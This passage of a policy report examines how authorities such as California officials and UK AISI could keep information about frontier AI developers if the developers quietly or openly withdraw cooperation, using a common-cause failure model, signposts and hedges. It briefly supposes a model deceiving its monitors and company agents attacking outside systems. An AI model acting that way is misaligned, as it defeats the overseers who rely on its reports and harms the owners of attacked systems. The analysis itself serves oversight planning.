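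Images and permits often reveal construction months before a site opens, so they give earlier warning than most sources, and they cost little compared with testing. But they don't show whether the chips inside are training a new model, answering customers' questions or running thousands of internal agents. A cloud company knows how many chips a developer rents and for how long, but its contracts usually keep this confidential, and a developer with its own data centers leaves no such record. Companies can also lease sites through intermediaries or spread the work over many smaller sites.

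### Company filings and court records

Listed companies have to publish financial reports every quarter and disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The incident rule concerns attacks on a company's own systems, so it may not apply when the company's agents attack someone else's systems. A privately held developer doesn't have to file these reports.

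A developer's suppliers might disclose information that the developer doesn't. When the cloud company CoreWeave prepared to sell shares in 2025, its prospectus disclosed a contract with OpenAI worth up to $11.9 billion. Such documents are easy to read and fairly reliable, because investors can sue over false ones, but they describe spending and general risks, not test results.

Court cases can bring out far more candid material, but much later. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo to the company's directors about Sam Altman's conduct, but the public learned of it only two years after the board dismissed Altman, from a deposition in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Someone has to pay for a lawsuit before any such document comes out, and a company can settle before the other side sees it or ask the judge to keep it sealed.

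### A year without cooperation

Suppose a large, privately held California developer begins using a new model internally and ends all voluntary cooperation on the same day, but still obeys the law. After six months it gives the model to a few approved partners, and the model never goes on general sale.

The table lists what each source could show about the new model. Entries marked J are judgments, based partly on how long similar discoveries took in 2026. The other entries follow from the assumptions or from what the source can measure.

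| Source | After one week | After three months | After one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid testing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, because only approved partners have the model |
| Victims and security firms | Probably nothing (J) | Perhaps an attack by an unidentified agent (J) | Perhaps several attacks traced to the developer, without the agents' reasoning (J) |
| Business customers | Nothing | Nothing | Perhaps a complaint from a partner, if its contract allows one (J) |
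| Employees | At most a confidential report to the attorney general (J) | Perhaps anonymous accounts in the press (J) | Public statements by people who have left, with few documents (J) |
| Power and chip records | The size of the developer's known data centers | The same, and new construction | Growth in computing capacity, but not its use |
| Securities filings | Nothing | Perhaps a large supply contract (J) | More about spending, nothing about behavior (J) |
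| Court discovery | Nothing | Nothing, unless a relevant case was already under way (J) | Some internal records, if a judge orders their release (J) |

After a week, officials might not know that the model exists. The developer's next confidential summary for Cal OES might be three months away, and it would be the developer's own account. To find out at that point whether the model had deceived its monitors, officials would need an employee who had seen the evidence and was willing to report it.

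Outsiders can learn something in a year, but much of what they learn might be about an old model. A developer that produced a new flagship every two months, as OpenAI did in late 2026, would have built about six more in that time.

The result would be better if the developer had put the model on general sale after six months, because testers would have had half a year to measure its abilities and common faults. But they would still have tested a version with safeguards and without the tools and permissions the model had inside the company.

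## Testing a set of instruments against a joint withdrawal

An authority with eight ways of learning about a developer is much less protected against losing that information if the developer can end most of them with one decision. The test below applies assumption-based planning to a set of instruments to find out how far they would fail together. A small team could probably do a first version in a few days using public documents.

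### The procedure

1. List every instrument through which the authority learns about the developers, including documents written for other readers.
2. Bring together the answers to the five questions for each instrument.
3. Mark what each instrument depends on, and look for anything that appears more than once.
4. Imagine that cooperation ends, first openly and then quietly.
5. Record what the authority would still know after one day, three months and a year.
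6. Choose hedges for the worst gaps, and signposts that would show a withdrawal had begun.

The third step takes the most thought, because shared dependencies are easy to miss. If two emergency pumps in a nuclear plant are meant to back each other up but draw water through the same pipe, a blockage in that pipe stops both. Engineers therefore look for components that share a design, a procedure, or a location. At an AI developer, the same executive may approve both testing agreements and system cards, and the same monitoring software may supply the facts for both incident reports and risk summaries.

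Money can be a shared dependency too. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) ask which technical methods for making AI safe would fail under the same conditions. One such condition is that a developer won't accept the "safety tax", the extra cost or lost performance that safety requires. Outside testing and detailed system cards also require a developer's staff time, so one round of budget cuts could reduce both.

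### A worked example

Suppose officials in California monitor two large developers that have cooperated well so far. A price war starts, and in the same week both companies decide to do only what the law requires. Each still releases a new flagship model every two months.

The second column of the table lists, by number, which of five questions make officials depend on the developer: whether a duty applies (1), who holds the evidence (2), who writes the account (3), who can check it (4) and what happens if the developer refuses (5). The next four columns describe an open withdrawal, and the last describes how a quiet one would differ. Entries about the future are judgments about how a law-abiding but uncooperative company would behave.

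| Instrument | Weak answers | Depends on | After one day | After three months | After a year | In a quiet withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing | 1, 2, 4, 5 | Company leaders; the White House | Results for past models | Nothing on the newest model | Nothing on about six flagships | Shorter tests, earlier checkpoints |
| Private assessors | 1 to 5 | Company leaders | Reports already published | Perhaps a published refusal | Nothing current | No second pilot, or a narrower one |
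| Voluntary system cards | 1, 2, 3, 5 | Company leaders | Cards for models on sale | No new cards | Old cards only | Later cards with fewer bad results |
| Joint pledges | 1, 2, 3, 5 | Company leaders | A list of signatories | The same list | The same list | No visible change |
| SB 53 transparency reports | 2, 3 | SB 53 | The latest report | A page on each new model sold | The same, and nothing on internal models | Thinner summaries |
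| SB 53 safety frameworks | 2, 3 | SB 53 | The current text | Perhaps a weaker text, with reasons | Weaker promises | New readings of unchanged wording |
| SB 53 incident reports | 1, 2, 3, 4 | SB 53 | Past reports | Clear cases only, perhaps none | Few reports, or none | Fewer searches of old logs |
| SB 53 summaries of internal risk | 2, 3, 4 | SB 53 | The latest summary | Perhaps one more | About four more, in the company's words | Vaguer wording |

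Four of the eight instruments depend on the companies' leaders and the other four on a single statute, so the officials have closer to two sources than eight. The price war would end the first four. The rest would survive it, but they are all documents that the developer writes from its own records. A broad victory for SpaceXAI in its free-speech case or an act of Congress that overrode state law could remove those.

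Officials would lose almost no knowledge on the first day of a withdrawal, but what they knew would then go out of date. After three months, each developer would have released one or two flagship models that no outsider had tested beforehand. An open withdrawal would give officials time to react, but in a quiet one they would keep receiving model cards, reports and invitations to briefings, and might still describe the arrangement as a success a year later.

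The team should repeat the test for other causes of withdrawal and from the positions of other authorities. British officials, for example, can read California's published reports and frameworks, but not the confidential incident reports and risk summaries. A White House request like the one reported in September 2026 would hurt British officials more than California officials, who have other sources besides UK AISI's tests.

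### The arithmetic of a shared cause

Nuclear risk analysts have a simple formula for this problem, the beta-factor model, which the American engineer Karl Fleming proposed in 1975. It deals with common-cause failures, in which several components fail for the same reason. Each component has a total probability of failure, *Q*. The model assumes that a fraction β of that probability comes from a shared cause that disables every component at once, and that the rest comes from separate causes. For *n* components, the probability that all of them fail is then roughly

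βQ + [(1 − β)Q]ⁿ

The first term is the shared cause, and the second is the chance that every component fails separately in the same period.

If four instruments each have a 10% chance of failing in a given year and fail independently, the chance of losing all four is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000. If half of each instrument's failures instead come from a cause that disables all four, the probability of that shared cause is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The separate failures add 0.05⁴, or about 0.000006, so the total is still about 0.05. The authority is then about 500 times as likely to lose all four instruments as it would be if they failed independently.

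These inputs are illustrative. Analysts can estimate β for pumps from decades of maintenance records, but nobody has comparable records for AI developers, and the few known cases suggest different values. All three of Twitter's voluntary arrangements lapsed under one owner, which suggests a very high β. Anthropic, however, published the system card for Mythos 5.1 on time even though UK AISI never got to test the model. This suggests a lower β, because whatever stopped the test didn't also stop publication. It therefore makes sense to try a range of values.

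| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Chance of losing all four | Compared with independence | With an independent source that fails 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 1 time | 0.00003 |
| 0.01 | 0.0011 | 11 times | 0.0003 |
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 101 times | 0.003 |
| 0.25 | 0.025 | 250 times | 0.0075 |
| 0.5 | 0.050 | 500 times | 0.015 |
| 0.9 | 0.090 | 900 times | 0.027 |

The result is very sensitive to small values of β. Even if only one failure in a thousand had a common cause, the chance of losing every instrument would double. A planner can therefore conclude that the one-in-10,000 estimate is too low without knowing whether β is 0.25 or 0.5.

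A fifth instrument with the same dependence would barely help. At β = 0.5, it would reduce the second term from six in a million to about three in ten million and leave the first term at 0.05. Making all five twice as reliable would help more, cutting the chance that they all fail together to about 0.025. Adding one independent source to the original four would cut the chance of total failure further, to 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015, even though that source's failure rate of 0.3 is three times that of any of the others.

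Dung and Mai make the same point about safety techniques with a starker example. Ten independent techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail in one case in ten billion. If their failures were perfectly correlated, they would all fail in one case in ten, which is worse than a single technique that fails 1% of the time. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different circumstances from the others over a more reliable one that fails when they do.

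The 30% figure has to be the chance that the source fails when the developer has already withdrawn, which may be higher than in an ordinary year. A company that stops admitting testers may also tell fewer employees about each model or stop selling its best one to the public. If the source then failed 60% of the time, the chance of losing everything would double to 0.03, and the source would be much less useful as a backup.

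The model also leaves out several things that matter here.

- Instruments can fail partly. A two-week test cut to one week is neither working nor broken, while the model recognizes only those two states.
- One failure can cause another, for example if a competitor's silence released Anthropic from its duty to match that company's safeguards. Engineers call this a cascading failure and treat it separately from a common cause.
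- The figures cover one year. A 5% annual chance becomes about 23% over five years, if the years are independent.
- Instruments differ in value. Losing a pledge costs an authority much less than losing tests of unreleased models.

The formula's most serious omission is quiet withdrawal. In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish components that fail simultaneously from a shock from those that fail over a period under rising stress, such as heat or humidity. An open withdrawal resembles a shock, but in a quiet one the instruments weaken over months, as they would under rising stress, and the authority may count them as working throughout. The formula gives the chance that the instruments stop working but doesn't account for how long it takes anyone to notice.

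### Signposts and agreed responses

Officials who notice a decline are less likely to put off acting until the next report if they have agreed in advance on what counts as a warning and how they will respond. The thresholds below are proposals for large developers, and no regulator is known to use them.

| Signpost | Recent practice | Threshold | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days between a model's release and its system card | 0 for GPT-6.2 Astra and Mythos 5.1 | 7 days | Ask for a reason in writing; check that the SB 53 report appeared on time |
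| Length of test access | 18 days for SecureBio with GPT-6.2 Astra | A third less than the average of the last three comparable tests, or no test | Ask the tester what it had to leave out |
| Weakened framework clauses | Large developers publish changes and reasons within 30 days | Any higher capability threshold, or any dropped promise to delay or to admit outsiders | Ask which existing models the old clause would have covered |
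| Assessors' publication rights | Transluce may publish what OpenAI refused | An assessor loses the right to report refusals or conclusions | Treat its later reports as partly the company's own |

Test runs are a better measure of the length of access than days. GPT-6 Astra's median run on UK AISI's simulated network took 42.6 hours, so a tester could complete about ten consecutive runs in 18 days. If the next model's runs took twice as long, the same 18 days would allow only about five, and the developer could still truthfully say that it had not shortened access.

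The quality of access can also fall while its length stays the same. According to *UK AISI early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the institute learned from its first tests that evaluators need a helpful-only version of a model alongside the normal one. If a developer stopped supplying that version, the authority should count it as a breach of the second threshold. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that there has been no common way to describe how much access an evaluator gets, and propose a classification. If testers used such a classification to report their access, officials could compare one year with the next without interpreting phrases like "deep access".

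For publication rights, officials could start from the Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which proposes that evaluators disclose at least the purpose and method of a test, the model and settings used, the limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest. SecureBio has gone further by publishing reports on its pre-release tests independently of the developers, including one on GPT-5.5. If an assessor with that record stopped publishing, or began to omit the model's settings, readers of its earlier reports could see the change.

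### False alarms

Any of these signposts can give a false alarm. A card may come out late because an editor is ill, or a tester may ask for a shorter visit because its staff are busy. Suppose that in any six months each of the four signposts has an independent 10% chance of giving a false alarm at each of five developers. Across those 20 signals, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Officials therefore need a stricter test than a single alarm before they do anything expensive.

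| Rule, over six months | Chance of a false alarm | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| One signpost trips anywhere | 88% | A letter |
| Two trip at the same developer | 24% | A formal request for records, and a check by an independent source |
| Two trip at each of two developers | 2.5% | Treat it as a joint withdrawal and use the hedges |

A stricter rule also misses more real withdrawals. Suppose each signpost has a 50% chance of tripping within six months at a company that is quietly withdrawing. Two or more would trip at that company 69% of the time. If two companies were withdrawing, the strictest rule would catch both only 47% of the time. Officials who wait for near certainty would therefore miss about half of all joint withdrawals in the first six months, which is a good reason to take the easier steps early.

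These figures assume that false alarms are independent, which may not be true. A serious security flaw could give every developer a good reason to shorten outside tests in the same month. Officials can ask each company for its reason and a date by which normal access will return. A company with a real security problem should be able to give both, and if access hasn't returned by that date, officials can stop accepting the reason.

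The interruption in Britain's access in autumn 2026 shows why a short loss is different from a false alarm. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that the AI minister credited a recent summit with King Charles III for the conversations that helped restore access. Britain had still missed the pre-release test of Mythos 5.1, even if someone looking back from late October could have called the September warning an overreaction. The proposed rules would have called for a letter after the missed test, which would have had little downside for Britain even if access had returned the next day.

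### Comparing the hedges

The five main hedges differ in what they cost, how soon they would help and how they affect companies' candor. The entries are judgments based on the cases in earlier sections.

| Hedge | Cost | Time before it helps | Effect on candor | Would still fail if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A legal right of access | Political effort, then expert staff | One to three years | Companies may volunteer less, but inspectors rely less on what they volunteer | A court or a higher legislature removed it |
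| Contracts with an exit notice | Low | Weeks or months | Little harm, since the company agreed to the terms | The developer refused to sign, or the notice period ran out |
| Required audits | High, mostly for developers | Two years or more | Depends on who appoints the auditor and who reads the report | The auditor saw only what the company selected |
| Funding for independent sources | Low to moderate | Months | Probably good, because hiding a problem becomes riskier | The model never left the company |
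| Access shared between allied institutes | Low in money, high in diplomacy | Months or years | Companies may give each institute less if others will see it | Washington objected, or the developer refused them all |

Of the five instruments, only a legal right of access could open a developer's internal systems against its will, but it is slow to enact. California's SB 53 took effect 15 months after the state's first frontier AI bill was vetoed, and it provides documents, not access. Charnock and colleagues note that the EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining the word. A law that copied it would leave its meaning to a dispute that could outlast several models. The law should instead specify the model versions, time and records that testers must get.

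An exit notice is a more modest instrument, under which a developer would promise to keep testers' access open for, say, 90 days after announcing that it wanted to leave. If the developer released a flagship model every two months, the notice would cover one or two more models and give officials time to arrange an alternative. It would also turn some quiet withdrawals into open ones, because narrowing the terms of access without notice would breach the contract. A government that buys the developer's products could make the notice a condition of the purchase, which would give the developer a reason to sign.

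Authorities can also, with very little effort, stagger the dates on which agreements end. Nuclear plants service identical pumps in different months so that a crew can discover a mistake on one pump before repeating it on another. If testing agreements with five developers all end in December, events that month could lead all five to refuse renewal. If the agreements end in different months, the first refusal gives authorities warning while the other four are still in force.

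Audits vary too much to be judged as a single instrument. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines four levels of assurance, from a time-limited review of one system to continuous checking designed to withstand deception by the company. According to the paper, even the best current outside assessments lack features that are standard in older industries. Requiring an audit at the lowest level could give officials another document that depends on the developer in the same way. An audit at the highest level would be close to permanent inspection, and few organizations today could carry one out.

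Funding independent sources is the best-value way to start quickly. A search for a fault that appears once in 1,000 long tasks costs about $150,000, and a grant can pay for it without any company's agreement. The money could also support victims' incident databases or legal help for employees who report dangers. None of this would reveal much about a model that a company keeps internal, so it can't replace a right of access.

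Shared access between allies may add little for models from American developers, because a single request from Washington could lead those developers to withhold models from every allied institute. The institutes do share methods. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries that have set up bodies like UK AISI, and several use its open-source testing software, Inspect. The AI Security Institute also circulates advice on evaluation from its counterparts in Singapore, Canada and France. But President Trump dismissed the idea of worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, so an alliance meant to withstand American pressure could even attract it. Shared access would be more useful if one member, such as the EU, had a legal right of access and could lawfully share what it found.

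In October 2026 the US government's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). If Congress made that an enforceable duty and left state law intact, American officials would no longer depend on SB 53 alone for incident reports. But developers would still hold the evidence under both laws, and a sweeping court ruling against compulsory disclosure might weaken both.

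The officials in the worked example would do well to ask for exit notices and staggered dates now, fund independent testing within the year, and press for inspection powers at the same time. A new California statute would fill their largest gap, but Congress could override it, as it could SB 53. At least one hedge should therefore depend on neither state law nor the developers.

### How the test goes wrong

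The most common mistake is to count instruments instead of what they depend on. A ministry can add a pledge, a second assessor and a longer system card in one year and report three more safeguards, even though the same executive can end all three. Grouping the instruments by what they depend on and counting the groups corrects this. Two groups may still not be independent if they have a hidden link, such as a law whose only evidence comes from the company's monitoring.

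A team can also imagine the wrong kind of failure. People find it easy to picture a chief executive announcing the end of cooperation, and the resulting plan will handle that case well. The team should spend at least as long on a year in which every document arrives but each is slightly worse than the last. It should also consider a failure that starts outside the developer, such as one caused by government pressure.

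Precise numbers can also mislead. Nobody knows whether the right β is 0.2 or 0.7, and arguing over the exact figure misses its purpose, which is to show that an independent source is worth more than another dependent one. If a small change in β would change a decision, the team should say so and not base the decision on the model.

Once companies know the thresholds, they can game them. A developer can meet a seven-day limit by publishing a nearly empty card on the day of release and filling it in later, or not at all. Officials can keep some thresholds private and rotate what they check, but they also need someone to read the cards, because a company that wants to mislead them will find it harder to fake a card's content than its publication date.

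An authority's hedges against withdrawal are often unusable in practice. It may have a right to records but no engineer who can read them, or a grant program that takes nine months to pay a tester. It should rehearse at least once a year, while relations with developers are still good, by requesting a model or a set of logs at short notice and measuring how long a usable answer takes.
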